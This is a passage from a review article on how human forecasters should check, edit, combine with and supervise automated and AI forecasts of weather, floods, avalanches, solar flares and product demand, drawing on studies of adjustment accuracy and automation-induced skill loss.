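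These results don't resolve the critique, because they measure how well the model follows daily flow throughout the year, not how well it predicts floods. Reviewers raised this in the public discussion of *Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts*. One commenter, Oliver Konold, pointed out that the 2024 study had at least evaluated forecasts of individual floods. He also warned that GraphCast's weather forecasts are smoother at longer lead times, which could make the river model underestimate flood peaks several days ahead, where it seems to have improved most. He asked, too, why the system doesn't use live gauge readings where they exist. River forecasters normally rely on these readings, so automated systems that don't use them lack one of the forecasters' main advantages.

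### ECMWF's flood model

ECMWF's new flood model has similar trouble with large floods. In *AIFL*, Taccari, Tazi and colleagues (2026) trained it on past weather and river flow from 18,588 river basins, then on ECMWF's weather forecasts so it could learn to correct their typical errors. They tested it at 2,003 gauges from January 2021 to September 2024.

The main results, with a median Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency of 0.53, are a best case because every day of the test used weather forecasts made one day ahead. When Taccari and colleagues used weather forecasts made more than five days ahead, the median fell below zero, so at a typical gauge the model did worse than forecasting the average flow every day. They also compared ECMWF's model with Google's earlier model at 1,218 gauges. Google's had a somewhat higher median score, but ECMWF's did better at 43% of the gauges.

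The flood results depend heavily on which thresholds the model has to pass:

| Size of flood | Caught, model's own thresholds | False alarms, model's own thresholds | Caught, observed thresholds | False alarms, observed thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-year | 39% | 15% | 50% | 58% |
| 5-year | 14% | 14% | 35% | 63% |
| 10-year | 0% | 0% | 25% | 71% |

These figures use the same-day rule, so they count some forecasts as wrong that were only slightly early or late. With the model's own thresholds, about 15% of its alarms for the smaller floods were false. The false-alarm rate was zero only for floods of the 10-year size or larger, but the model raised no alarms at that level and so missed every such flood. The figures in the paper by Taccari and colleagues therefore don't support their statement, in ECMWF's August 2026 announcement of the model, that they had found "zero false alarms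 across all return periods up to 50 years".

The announcement also presents as a success the model's forecast of the flood that Storm Henk caused at the Belgian gauge at Straimont in January 2024. The model gave a clear signal six days before the peak, which the announcement describes as roughly a 20-year flood. That fits the model's thresholds, which were unusually low at this gauge, but by the observed thresholds it was about a 5-year flood.

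Some individual forecasts were very accurate. One day ahead, the model predicted 55.5 cubic metres per second for 3 January, and the observed peak was 56.5. But the forecast issued on 27 December missed the flood because the weather forecast underestimated the rain. Forecasts issued from 1 to 3 January put the flow on 4 January at about 70, but it fell to 53. A hydrologist might have caught either error, but Taccari and colleagues didn't compare the model with forecasters. They next plan to compare it with GloFAS, which is also automated.

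## When a human change improves an automated forecast

A hydrologist who could have caught the errors in ECMWF's flood forecasts might also have made some accurate forecasts worse. Forecasters have to decide whether to change a forecast before they know which version is better. A change is more likely to help if the forecaster has information that the system lacks, if the case lies outside the system's training data, if past feedback has taught the forecaster when to step in, if there is time to act, and if the expected benefit outweighs the drawbacks. The evidence is strongest for the first condition. A case outside the training data is a good reason to doubt the automated forecast, but not enough reason to change it in a particular direction.

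Some of the best evidence comes from companies and services outside weather and river forecasting that keep both the automated forecast and the edited one.

### Information the system lacks

In the 1950s the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas and found that the formulas usually did at least as well. But he also described a case in which anyone should overrule a formula. If a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and you then learn that the professor has just broken a leg, you would drop the prediction even if the formula had a good record.

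In Paul Meehl's example, a formula predicts whether someone will go to the cinema, and a person who knows that he has broken his leg can improve on the prediction. The broken leg is easy to verify, has a large and obvious effect, isn't in the formula, and is too rare for a statistician to estimate its effect from past cinema visits. An unplanned dam release gives a river forecaster a similar reason to change a forecast, but a vague sense that tonight will be colder than the guidance does not. In 1989 Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reported that clinicians allowed to overrule a formula saw too many exceptions and so made more wrong changes than right ones.

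The Met Office's forecasts of solar flares, bursts of radiation that can black out radio, allow an unusually clean test of whether human changes help. The forecaster sorts each group of sunspots into a class, and a formula turns the historical flare rate for that class into a probability. If groups in that class have produced an average of 0.2 flares a day each, the chance of at least one in the next 24 hours is 1 − e^(−0.2), or 18%. The formula doesn't account for whether the sunspots are growing or shrinking, or for the current strength of the Sun's X-rays, but the forecaster can check both and change the figure.

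Murray, Bingham and colleagues (2017), in *Flare forecasting at the Met Office Space Weather Operations Centre*, compared 1,489 forecasts of moderately strong solar flares from July 2015 to July 2016, before and after forecasters edited them. Editing cut the Brier score from 0.090 to 0.060, a 33% improvement. The effective sample is smaller than 1,489 because the forecasts overlapped, with a new 24-hour forecast issued every six hours, and the year had only 57 such flares.

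This gain was large partly because the guidance was weak. Flares occurred in 9.5% of the forecast periods, and forecasting 9.5% every time would have scored 0.086, which is better than the formula's score. The forecasters mostly lowered probabilities that were too high. Based on the score components that Murray and colleagues calculated, almost two-thirds of the improvement came from better calibration, which software could probably have achieved. The rest came from distinguishing active periods from quiet ones, where the forecasters' extra information probably helped.

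*Solar flare forecasting at the UK Met Office* (Bingham, Jackson and colleagues, 2019) compared the Met Office's four-day flare forecasts for 2016 to 2018 with a simple rule based on the frequency of flares over the previous 120 days. It found no consistent evidence that the forecasters, who had beaten the formula, also beat this rule.

Swiss avalanche forecasters have another kind of information, such as observers' reports of recent avalanches and weak layers in the snow. *Can model-based avalanche forecasts match the discriminatory skill of human danger-level forecasts?* (Techel, Purves and colleagues, 2025) compared the official danger levels with three models over three winters. If a forecast is good, avalanches should become much more frequent as the forecast danger rises. The frequency of natural avalanches typically rose by a factor of about 2.2 with each step up the forecasters' scale,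 and by 1.6 to 2.1 with each equivalent step in the models. For avalanches that people set off, the factors were 1.5 to 1.7 for the forecasters and about 1.5 for the models.

The forecasters' lead was small, and for natural avalanches their lead over the best model was not statistically significant. The forecasters could also see the models' output, while the models had no field reports. The study compared whole bulletins rather than individual changes, so it can't show how much of the lead came from the forecasters' judgement and how much from the field reports. If developers fed those reports into the models, the lead might shrink.

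### Strong and weak reasons for a change

Companies that forecast demand for their products have much larger archives. Software predicts each product's sales for the next week or month, and staff adjust the figure if they expect something unusual, such as a promotion. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, studied more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. In three of the companies, adjustments improved accuracy on average. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while smaller ones often reduced accuracy. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones, which suggests that staff were too optimistic about sales.

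An earlier version of the study, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), shows how often staff moved the forecast in the right direction. "Large" here means above the median size for that company and direction:

| | Small increase | Large increase | Small decrease | Large decrease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three manufacturers | 55% | 74% | 63% | 79% |
| One retailer | 36% | 61% | 77% | 82% |

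For small increases, the retailer's staff would have done better by tossing a coin.

Making every change larger wouldn't help, though. Fildes and colleagues assume that people make large changes when they have reliable information and small ones when they are hedging. If so, doubling a small change would only give more weight to a guess. The Weather Prediction Center's temperature forecasts showed a milder version of this pattern, with small changes helping less than large ones.

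A change in the right direction can also be too big. If the guidance is 3 degrees too low, raising it by less than 6 degrees reduces the error, and raising it by more increases it. At the manufacturers, about a third of upward adjustments were in the wrong direction, and another third were in the right direction but overshot.

A classroom experiment gives a better idea of what kind of information is worth acting on. Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, had 69 participants play a game in which they decided how much of a product to order each period. A standard formula recommended an order, and in some versions a large language model did too. The average scores, based on profit, were:

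| Who placed the order | Score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Person who saw the formula's recommendation | 0.466 |
| Language model that saw the formula's recommendation | 0.482 |
| Person who saw both recommendations | 0.534 |
| Language model, with a person's advice every four periods | 0.464 |

People who made the final decision therefore improved on both the formula and the language model. In one game, some orders never arrived, but the formula kept counting them as stock on its way and so ordered too little. The language model sometimes made the same mistake. Participants ordered more than the model recommended, much as Meehl's reader would ignore the formula after hearing about the broken leg. They also tended to depart from its recommendations after sudden jumps in demand, and they ordered fewer blazers in summer and more as autumn approached.

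The gain would probably be smaller in weather forecasting. The game's formula assumed steady demand, while a weather model already accounts for the season and the latest observations. A forecaster who lowers tonight's forecast temperature because it is November is using information the model has already used.

### Cases outside the training data

An automated system can be much less reliable in conditions that its training data don't cover. But a forecaster who knows only that the forecast might be wrong doesn't know which way to change it. Suppose a heatwave is hotter than anything in a model's training data, and the forecast is equally likely to be 3 degrees too high or 3 degrees too low. If the forecaster raises it by 3 degrees, it will be either exactly right or 6 degrees off. The average error is still 3 degrees, but the largest possible error has doubled. The forecaster would do better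 to leave the number unchanged and give a wider range around it.

A forecaster who understands the physics may know the likely direction of a model's error. Thick wildfire smoke blocks sunlight, for example, so if a model ignores smoke, its forecast maximum temperature will probably be too high. AI models also tend to make intense storms too weak, as AICON did with Typhoon Sinlaku, so raising the forecast wind speed is more likely to help than lowering it.

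There is little direct evidence on whether people do better than automated systems in truly unfamiliar conditions. The closest evidence is that Australian forecasters improved the extreme heat forecasts in Black Summer, but these were for temperatures that a station exceeds 3% of the time, which are unusual rather than unprecedented. Techel and colleagues leave open how avalanche models could handle rare or unseen conditions, and want human expertise as a safeguard where data are sparse or the situation is changing quickly.

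### Learning when to step in

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had studied errors in expert judgement, and Gary Klein, also a psychologist, had studied how firefighters and other professionals make good decisions quickly. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust if the environment is regular enough to offer reliable cues and the expert has had long practice with quick, clear feedback. An expert's confidence is not a reliable guide to whether the intuition is correct.

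Everyday weather forecasting mostly meets these conditions, because forecasters can check their prediction of tomorrow's maximum temperature the next day. But to judge a change, they also need to know how accurate the forecast would have been without it. Suppose the guidance is 20°C, the forecaster raises it to 23°C, and the temperature reaches 21°C. The forecaster may be pleased with an error of two degrees, but the guidance was off by only one. Without such comparisons, forecasters in Australia's Northern Territory didn't notice that their changes were making the forecasts worse.

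Kahneman and Klein also noted that professionals can be skilled at some parts of a job and not at others. This fits the Winnipeg experiment, where Carlsen did well with cloud but badly with rain and snow. A service therefore needs to score each kind of change separately.

When important cases are rare, it takes a long time to show that a forecaster's changes improve the forecast. If the changes help 60% of the time, it takes about 100 of them to show with reasonable confidence that the forecaster is doing better than chance. Brooks counted only about 14 important cases a year for one town, so reaching 100 would take about seven years, and the automated guidance would probably have changed by then. Pooling the records of many forecasters and towns would be quicker, but it would hide differences between them.

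Avalanche forecasters get worse feedback than weather forecasters. Many avalanches go unreported, and when a slope doesn't slide, nobody knows whether a skier would have set it off. Techel and colleagues had no reliable record of places without avalanches, so they compared the reported avalanches with a sample of ordinary mountain locations.

Even good feedback doesn't always change what people do. At the manufacturers that Fildes and colleagues studied, 33% of the adjustments made just after a wrong-way change also went the wrong way, compared with 32% overall, so staff seem to have learned little from the mistake. Fildes and colleagues also cite a 1995 experiment by Lim and O'Connor in which people kept making harmful adjustments even though a screen showed that these were costing them money. A weather service may therefore have to block some kinds of edit instead of just showing forecasters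 their scores.

### Time, gain and cost

A forecaster's change to an automated forecast has to reach users while they can still act on it, which is why France issues flash-flood warnings without a forecaster's approval. Swiss avalanche forecasters have more time. They meet at 3 pm and publish a bulletin at 5 pm for the next 24 hours. A solar flare affects the space around Earth within minutes, so forecasters have to change the forecast probability of a flare before it starts.

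People have usually improved automated weather forecasts most at short lead times, but a retail experiment by Revilla and colleagues found nearly the opposite. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results: automated forecasts did best at short range when demand was very uncertain, while people improved forecasts at long range when conditions were stable. One possible reason is that retail staff may know their company's plans months ahead, while a weather forecaster's fresh observations lose much of their value within a day or two.

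If there is time, the forecaster can weigh the possible results of a change:

expected gain = (probability it helps × gain) − (probability it harms × loss) − cost of the change

Changing a forecast takes the forecaster's time, may delay the forecast and draws attention from other work. Forecasters can use Australia's intervention matrix to judge more roughly whether a change is worth making, without calculating the possible harm.

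Suppose the guidance for a winter night gives a minimum of 1°C. The forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that the cloud will clear and the temperature will fall to −1°C. Otherwise, the guidance will be right. If the official forecast says −1°C, the council will spend £10,000 on salting the roads. Salting would prevent £50,000 of damage if they freeze, so the gain is £40,000 if the forecaster's change proves right and the loss is £10,000 if it doesn't. The change itself costs £200 in time and delay. The expected gain is

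(0.3 × £40,000) − (0.7 × £10,000) − £200 = £4,800

The change is worth making for the council even though it will probably be wrong. It raises the expected error from 0.6 to 1.4 degrees, so it scores much worse on accuracy.

A forecaster who issued −1°C while expecting 1°C would also be inconsistent in Murphy's sense. A better solution is to leave the forecast at 1°C and tell the council there is a 30% chance of −1°C. The council would still salt the roads, and people with different costs could make their own decisions.

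The result depends heavily on that 30%, because the change saves money only if the chance of freezing is above about 20%. If the roads had frozen on only 15% of past nights when the forecaster gave a 30% chance, the council would lose an average of £2,700 each time it acted on such a change. The forecaster's probabilities therefore need checking against past outcomes, as the computer's do.

The size of a gain or loss in accuracy matters as much as its probability. At the manufacturers in the demand study, upward adjustments lowered the median error from 20.2% to 17.6% but raised the mean from 29.1% to 39.6%, because very large mistakes outweighed the more common improvements. Downward adjustments, which can't take a sales forecast below zero, lowered the mean error from 46.9% to 26.6%.

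Accuracy may also be the wrong measure of the benefit of a human change. Chakravorti and colleagues describe a bakery study in which AI support made sales forecasts more accurate and reduced waste, but also reduced sales. If running out of bread costs more than throwing some away, the baker may be better off with a forecast that is slightly too high.

### Combining instead of overriding

A forecaster doesn't have to replace the automated forecast to improve it. The forecaster can make a separate forecast and let software combine the two. Let *a* be the typical error of the automated forecast and *h* that of the human one, both measured as root-mean-square errors after removing any steady bias. Let *r* be the correlation between the two sets of errors, which is 1 if they always rise and fall together and 0 if they are unrelated. The best weight for the human forecast is

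(a² − r·a·h) ÷ (a² + h² − 2r·a·h)

and the automated forecast gets the rest. Suppose the automated forecast has an error of 2.0 degrees and the forecaster a slightly larger error of 2.2:

| Correlation between errors | Weight on the forecaster | Error of the combination |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% | 1.81 |
| 0.8 | 27% | 1.97 |
| 0.91 | 0% | 2.00 |

A less accurate forecaster can therefore improve an automated forecast if the two make different mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, combining the forecasts reduces the error by almost 10%. At 0.8 the reduction is less than 2%, which may not be worth the forecaster's time. Better automated guidance also makes it harder for the forecaster to contribute. If the automated error fell to 1.5 degrees while the forecaster's error stayed at 2.2 and the correlation at 0.8, there would no longer be a reason to give the forecaster's opinion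 any positive weight.

A forecaster who starts from the guidance tends to repeat its mistakes. The Swiss avalanche service has tried to avoid this. According to PreventionWeb, three forecasters assess the danger independently, agree on a forecast at the 3 pm briefing, and only then consult an AI model as a second opinion. Frank Techel, a forecaster there and an author of the avalanche study, said that the computer sometimes reaches a slightly different conclusion because it analyses the data differently. But independent assessments take more work than editing a draft.

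The combining formula also needs a record of both forecasts, which a new model doesn't have. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, work out when a person can safely use an AI forecast without knowing exactly how good it is. If the AI has some minimum skill, and its errors are unrelated to the person's or tend to go the opposite way, giving the AI forecast a cautious weight is guaranteed to improve the person's average result. If the errors tend to go the same way, the guarantee holds only if the AI is good enough, and the person's forecast poor enough, to offset this tendency.

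In the tests that Byun and Wilder examined, people and language models tended to make errors in the same direction. Asking the models to look for things others might have missed reduced this tendency but didn't reliably remove it. In 2025, hurricane forecasters had no operational record for DeepMind's model. A service can get a record sooner by comparing a new model's hindcasts with the official forecasts issued at the time.

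The longest test of combining human and automated weather forecasts took place in Melbourne. Harvey Stern, of the Bureau of Meteorology, first compared the official forecasts with those of an automated system he had developed, over 100 days in early 2005. *Combining Human and Computer Generated Forecasts Using a Knowledge Based System* reports that the official forecasts explained 42.3% of the variation in rain and temperature, the automated ones 43.2%, and a weighted combination 50.2%. Combining them could help this much because the two sets of forecasts often differed. But Stern worked out the weights afterwards, which can make a combination look better than it would have been in practice.

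A real-time trial followed, with a new seven-day forecast every day from 20 August 2005 to 15 May 2008. Stern's *Combining Automated and Human Predictions* gives one example of how the system calculated the chance of rain. It averaged a statistical model's 62% with the American GFS model's 100% to get 81%, then averaged this with its own forecast from the day before, 65%, to get 73%. Finally, it averaged the 73% with the official forecast's 47% to get 60%, so the forecasters' latest view made up half of the result.

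Over the 1,000 days, the combined forecasts were right about whether it would rain 6.6% more often than the official ones. They also lowered the mean squared error for temperature by 0.81. A typical official error of about 2.46 degrees, as in the first 70 days, would fall to about 2.29. The improvements for thunderstorms and fog were smaller. In those 70 days, combining the forecasts didn't improve temperature predictions for the next day. The official forecasts were better for wind, which the system predicted without human input.

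These results show that the Bureau could have improved its official forecasts by combining them with automated ones. They are weaker evidence that the forecasters were still needed, because the published results of the real-time trial don't compare the combination with the best automated forecast alone. The rain comparison was also somewhat unfair to the forecasters. They described the weather in words, which Stern converted to probabilities using a set of rules, and they might have chosen better probabilities themselves.

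A fixed weight also works badly when the forecaster knows something decisive. Suppose the guidance predicts a river flow of 800 cubic metres per second, but a dam operator has just confirmed that the gates will stay shut, limiting the flow to 500. With a 27% weight on the forecaster's figure, the combination would still predict about 720. The forecaster should overrule the combination or, preferably, enter the operator's plan and rerun the model. Stern cites a similar warning from the forecasting researchers Sanders and Ritzman that human judgement is hard to build into a statistical process when the information arrives at the last minute.

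## Whether people who only monitor keep the skill to step in

A forecaster who supervises automated forecasts has to recognise a rare failure and know what to forecast instead. Forecasters have usually learned to do both by making forecasts every day, work that automation takes away. Those who only supervise could therefore lose the skills they need to step in. People have made this argument for about fifty years, but mostly with evidence from factories, cockpits and laboratories, and very little direct evidence comes from weather or river forecasting.

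### Snellman's "meteorological cancer"

In the 1970s Leonard Snellman headed the scientific services division of the National Weather Service's Western Region. He wanted more automated guidance, but he objected to the idea, then popular with some managers, that forecasters should handle only the first few hours and leave the rest to MOS. In *Operational Forecasting Using Automated Guidance* (1977), he wrote that a forecaster could already come to work, accept the guidance, put it into words and go home without using any knowledge of meteorology. He called the slow spread of this habit "meteorological cancer".

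Offices contributed to the problem by usually criticising forecasters who departed from the guidance and were wrong, but seldom praising those who departed from it and were right. Copying the guidance was therefore safer, even for someone who could have improved it. Snellman also asked whether forecasters who accept the guidance until a crisis can perform well when one comes, comparing them to athletes who play in important games without ever practising.

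His evidence of decline was weak, as he partly admitted. National forecasts of surface weather maps stopped improving after 1969, but the computer guidance had also improved little since 1966. Forecasts for Chicago got slightly worse over six years and then recovered in two. He thought forecasters might have become reluctant to depart from the guidance, but wrote that he needed more information to be confident.

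His region responded by sending each office a weekly score from December 1975, showing how much its rain probabilities improved on MOS, and ranking the offices against each other. The forecasters' lead over MOS had been shrinking, but that winter they issued the region's best rain probabilities so far. People are unlikely to relearn a lost skill in four months, so the earlier decline was probably due to less effort rather than lost skill. However, this was only one winter, and there was no comparison group of offices without scores.

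About thirty years later, Stern replied that the predicted decline had not happened, since forecasts had kept getting more accurate. But the guidance was improving too, and an official forecast can get better while the forecaster gets worse. For example, if the guidance has an average error of 3 degrees and the forecaster reduces it by 10%, the official error is 2.7 degrees. If the guidance error later falls to 2 degrees and the forecaster no longer reduces it at all, the official error still falls to 2 degrees. Even that loss of added value wouldn't prove that the forecaster had lost skill, because better guidance leaves less to correct.

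### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, made a more general argument about people who run industrial plants and fly aircraft in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She pointed out that designers who automate a job because people are unreliable still leave people the parts the designers can't automate. The operator then has to watch the system and take over when it fails. A failure usually means that something unusual is happening, so the operator needs more skill than normal despite having had less practice.

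People more easily recall knowledge that they use often, and they learn how a process behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge therefore doubted that classroom teaching could replace practice. She noted a concern that the first automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Operators also need an up-to-date picture of the process. Manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but someone who has to step in suddenly can't.

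Laboratory studies published in 1950 showed that even highly motivated people can't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can replace the watcher, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. People also can't check a computer's decisions one by one if it works faster and uses more information than they can. They can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", since it is unclear why human judgement should decide if the computer is there because that judgement wasn't good enough.

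Not all of this applies to forecasting, because the weather changes constantly and forecasters often have hours to respond. The half-hour limit may matter for someone waiting for a flash-flood alert on a quiet night, but it has little bearing on how well a forecaster compares two weather maps. The point about rarely used knowledge is more relevant. If the guidance for a town is badly wrong on 2% of days, a forecaster who works 200 shifts a year meets about four such days. If better guidance cuts this to 0.5%, the forecaster meets about one. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

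Rare failures are also harder to act on, even if the forecaster's skill stays the same. Suppose a forecaster becomes suspicious on 80% of the days when the guidance is badly wrong, and on 10% of the days when it isn't. These are the results over 1,000 days:

| Share of days with bad guidance | Correct suspicions | False suspicions | Share of suspicions that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16 | 98 | 14% |
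| 0.5% | 4 | About 100 | 4% |

A forecaster who overrode the better guidance whenever they suspected an error would nearly always be wrong to do so. It would make more sense to respond to a suspicion by checking the observations again.

### Five ways supervision can fail

Loss of practice is only one reason why a supervisor might miss a failure or respond badly to it:

| Problem | Evidence from forecasters | Evidence from other work |
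|---|---|---|
| Loss of practice | Ambiguous dips in American scores before 1975 | Differences between experienced and inexperienced plant operators |
| Reduced attention | No direct measurement | Laboratory tests of people watching for rare signals |
| Excessive trust | Forecasters' own worries about relying too much on AI | Operators' poor monitoring of systems that have long worked well |
| Distrust after visible errors | Australian complaints that the guidance jumped around | A study of operators who redid the computer's decisions |
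| Accepting realistic output as fact | Interviews in which realistic output encouraged trust | Control systems that hide a developing fault |

Psychologists call it complacency when people check a system less because it has been reliable, and automation bias when they favour its output over other evidence. Forecasters may be prone to both, but the accuracy tests more often showed them underusing good guidance. Forecasters in Australia's Northern Territory made good guidance worse throughout a dry season, and hurricane forecasters gave DeepMind's model too little weight in 2025. Such tests can miss complacency, because they compare the official forecast with the guidance. This comparison reveals harmful edits, but when forecasters leave a bad forecast uncorrected, the two are the same.

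Distrust of automation can also cause problems. Bainbridge cites a study in which operators performed worse with computer help because they still made every decision themselves and had to check the computer as well. A forecaster who distrusts the guidance and reworks all of it is in much the same position.

Automation doesn't always reduce attention. In another study she cites, pilots reported that with the autopilot on, they planned less deeply when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, but more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency. The researchers suggested that in an emergency the autopilot freed the pilots to think. Similarly, a forecaster who no longer has to edit temperatures could spend the time studying a dangerous storm.

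Realistic output can make a failure hard to see. In a factory, an automatic controller can compensate for a developing fault until it is too late to fix, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". Weather models often don't, because a forecast map can show realistic fronts and storms in the wrong places, and the error can't be seen from the map alone. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* notes that forecasters value physically plausible output and recognisable weather patterns, and it presents case studies partly to build their trust. Forecasters have good reason to doubt an implausible map, but plausibility is much weaker evidence that a forecast is right.

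### How forecasters judge AI guidance

The most detailed evidence on trust comes from *Exploring NWS Forecasters’ Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness* (Cains, Wirz and colleagues, 2024), a study based on interviews with 16 National Weather Service forecasters between October 2021 and May 2022. The forecasters had a median of 16 years' experience in the service, and each rated the trustworthiness of one new AI product from 0 to 10. Nine saw a product that predicts what type of thunderstorm will form, and seven saw one that predicts large hail.

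After a short introduction, the ratings ranged from 2 to 8, and three forecasters declined to give one because they knew too little. Those who gave middling scores said the output looked realistic and matched their understanding of storms. The forecasters then read about the product's method, training data, accuracy and developers. The final ratings ranged from 3.5 to 9, and most were 7 or higher.

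Information about past accuracy raised trust for 14 of the 16 forecasters, but two trusted the storm product less when they learned that its developers had trained it on one weather model and applied it to another. One forecaster raised a rating from 2 to 8 but still wanted personal experience before trusting the product further. Cains and colleagues connect this gradual process with what Robert Hoffman, a researcher on expertise, calls "progressive trusting".

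These ratings measure how much the forecasters trusted the products, but not whether that trust was justified. A good supervisor needs to trust a product less when it is about to fail, and none of the forecasters had to find a failure during the interviews. Cains and colleagues suggest comparing what forecasters say with what they do in training and on shift.

*National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters' Perceptions of AI/ML* (Wirz, Demuth and colleagues, 2024) draws on the same 16 interviews and 13 later ones about coastal fog, so the two studies are not independent. None of the 29 forecasters opposed using AI, though opponents may have declined to take part or kept quiet. Several worried that AI would miss rare events or that people would rely on it in conditions its training data didn't cover.

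Some of the forecasters' answers show how excessive trust could begin. One would probably assume that a product using machine learning was better than one without it, but admitted this might be the wrong way to think. Several believed that AI guidance keeps learning from its mistakes. Developers generally leave a trained model unchanged until they retrain it, so a forecaster who thinks it is still learning might expect a fault to disappear and stop watching for it.

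Most forecasters seem to care more about whether guidance works than about whether it uses AI. *An Assessment of How Domain Experts Evaluate Machine Learning in Operational Meteorology* surveyed forecasters and researchers at an American testing event in 2021 and found few differences between how they judged machine-learning products and how they judged other guidance.

### Where new experts will come from

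Many of today's supervisors learned the job when people still edited most forecasts. The Australian forecasters who improved the extreme heat forecasts in Black Summer worked for a service that had been editing seven-day forecast grids since 2008. Their success doesn't show that people who start after routine editing has ended could do the same.

A loss of skill could take decades to appear. Suppose forecasters have 30-year careers and a service replaces a thirtieth of them each year. Ten years after it stops routine editing, a third of its forecasters have never done any. After 20 years, two-thirds haven't, and fewer colleagues are left to teach them.

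Zhang, Wang and colleagues worry in *Navigating Through Turbulence* (2025, revised 2026) about how people will enter the profession, because AI may take over routine forecasting, first-pass analysis and routine quality control, which have traditionally been entry-level work. They fear that the field could grow at the senior end while "the first rung on the ladder thins".

Some hope that new scientists will learn to question forecasts instead of producing them. For example, an AI weather model produces a forecast in minutes, so most of an early-career scientist's work would be deciding whether to trust it. They would need to know what to compare it with, whether the model smooths away extremes, and whether the weather station used to check the forecast has a break in its record.

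This is a sensible description of the job, but it does not settle whether people can learn to judge forecasts without having made many themselves. Zhang and colleagues recommend a solid grounding in physics and mathematics, and projects with real observations and models. They also warn that generative AI can give students a working answer before they understand the problem. Their article is an opinion piece without data on forecasters' skill, and they acknowledge that their experience is mostly in physical science and modelling rather than operational forecasting.

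### Ways to keep the skill

Bainbridge suggested giving operators manual control for a short period in each shift. A forecaster could do something similar by making a forecast for one or two places before looking at the guidance. Swiss avalanche forecasters already assess the danger independently before they consult their AI model. A service could also keep a record of these unaided forecasts to see whether its forecasters' skill was falling. But no published study seems to have tested whether this practice preserves skill. Forecasts made without any computer model would also be poor beyond about a day, so the exercise would mostly give practice in working out what the weather is doing now.

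Better evidence supports scoring forecasters regularly. Scores seem to have revived American forecasters' interest in beating the guidance in 1975, and they led forecasters in the Northern Territory to leave good guidance alone. In both cases the forecasts improved. However, ranking offices today by how far they beat the guidance might encourage forecasters to edit forecasts that are already good. A service could avoid this by also crediting forecasters when they correctly decide not to intervene.

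Simulated events let people practise handling failures that they would rarely meet at work. A trainer could replay an old storm with the observations and guidance arriving in their original order. The trainer should include cases in which the guidance was right, or trainees would learn always to distrust it. Hindcasts would also let the trainer find a new model's worst errors before the service starts using it. Most of the forecasters whom Cains and colleagues surveyed considered it essential to examine a new product's past forecasts during training, but the researchers didn't test whether this helped forecasters catch errors. Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training should teach general ways of solving problems rather than fixed responses.

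Comparing models every day is a less demanding form of practice. Göcke and colleagues consider such evaluation essential before a national weather service fully adopts an AI model. The US National Hurricane Center also tested AI tools before using them for operational decisions, and its science operations officer, Wallace Hogsett, described the 2025 season as "all about experimentation", according to WFSU's *How AI technology is impacting hurricane forecasting* (2026). At DWD, daily comparisons helped forecasters find AICON's recurring faults. Such comparisons are less likely to reveal a fault that all the models share, or one that appears only once in many years.

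Rotating people between forecasting, system design and advising users might also help, because designers would see failures at first hand and forecasters would learn how the system works. The closest thing to evidence is an anecdote from Snellman, who thought Chicago's forecasts had improved after 1951 because the office moved into the same building as the University of Chicago's meteorologists. However, someone who spends one week in four at the forecasting desk gets only a quarter of the practice there.

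Designers can also build explanations into the guidance. One forecaster told Wirz and colleagues that people trusted the National Blend more once they could see what went into it. The extra trust helps only when the blend deserves it that day, so an explanation should be judged by whether it helps forecasters tell good guidance from bad. Bainbridge argued that people can trace a disagreement with a computer only if it uses methods they can follow, even if other methods would be more efficient. That is difficult for AI weather models, since hurricane experts say they don't know why DeepMind's model gets its forecasts right.

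### Whether the old skills still matter

Some of the skills that forecasters are losing may not be worth keeping. Editing grids can teach people more about the software than about the atmosphere. *A Vision for Numerical Weather Prediction in 2030* (2020) expects forecasters and users to agree, before a forecast is made, on how probable a type of weather must be for the users to act. Reaching that agreement can take long conversations, and the article doesn't expect AI to take over this work soon. Stuart and colleagues want training to cover AI, probabilities and communication.

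AI models also fail in new ways. Forecasters can more easily recognise AICON's false heavy rain on coastlines if they know the model's typical errors, which they wouldn't learn from decades of drawing weather maps. A supervisor also needs to know what weather the training data covered and why training a model to minimise average error makes its forecast storms too weak.

Forecasters still need to understand typhoons to recognise that a forecast typhoon is too weak. They may not need to do the old tasks, but they need much of the knowledge they used to gain from them. Zhang and colleagues warn that if universities cut core science to make room for machine learning, they could produce graduates who can run models but can't evaluate them.

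Losing the skill to step in matters more when a service plans to use it. On a small French stream with less than an hour's warning, no forecaster reviews the automatic alert, so there is little such skill to lose. A river forecast centre that relies on someone to correct the forecast below a dam has more to lose. Pagano and colleagues' advice to plan for how automation changes people's behaviour applies most strongly there. Stuart and colleagues expect more automation to require more technical training and expertise, and to raise labour costs. A service that automates to save money but keeps forecasters for emergencies should subtract the cost of their practice from the savings.

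## Warnings, advice and responsibility: how much needs a person

People who expect computers to take over prediction often expect forecasters to move into communication. That can mean four different jobs: deciding whether to warn, writing the text, advising particular users, and taking responsibility for the result. Computers already issue some warnings and have begun to draft forecast text. They do less advising, and they can't be held responsible for a bad forecast, but this doesn't mean that a person has to approve every warning.

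### Turning a probability into a warning

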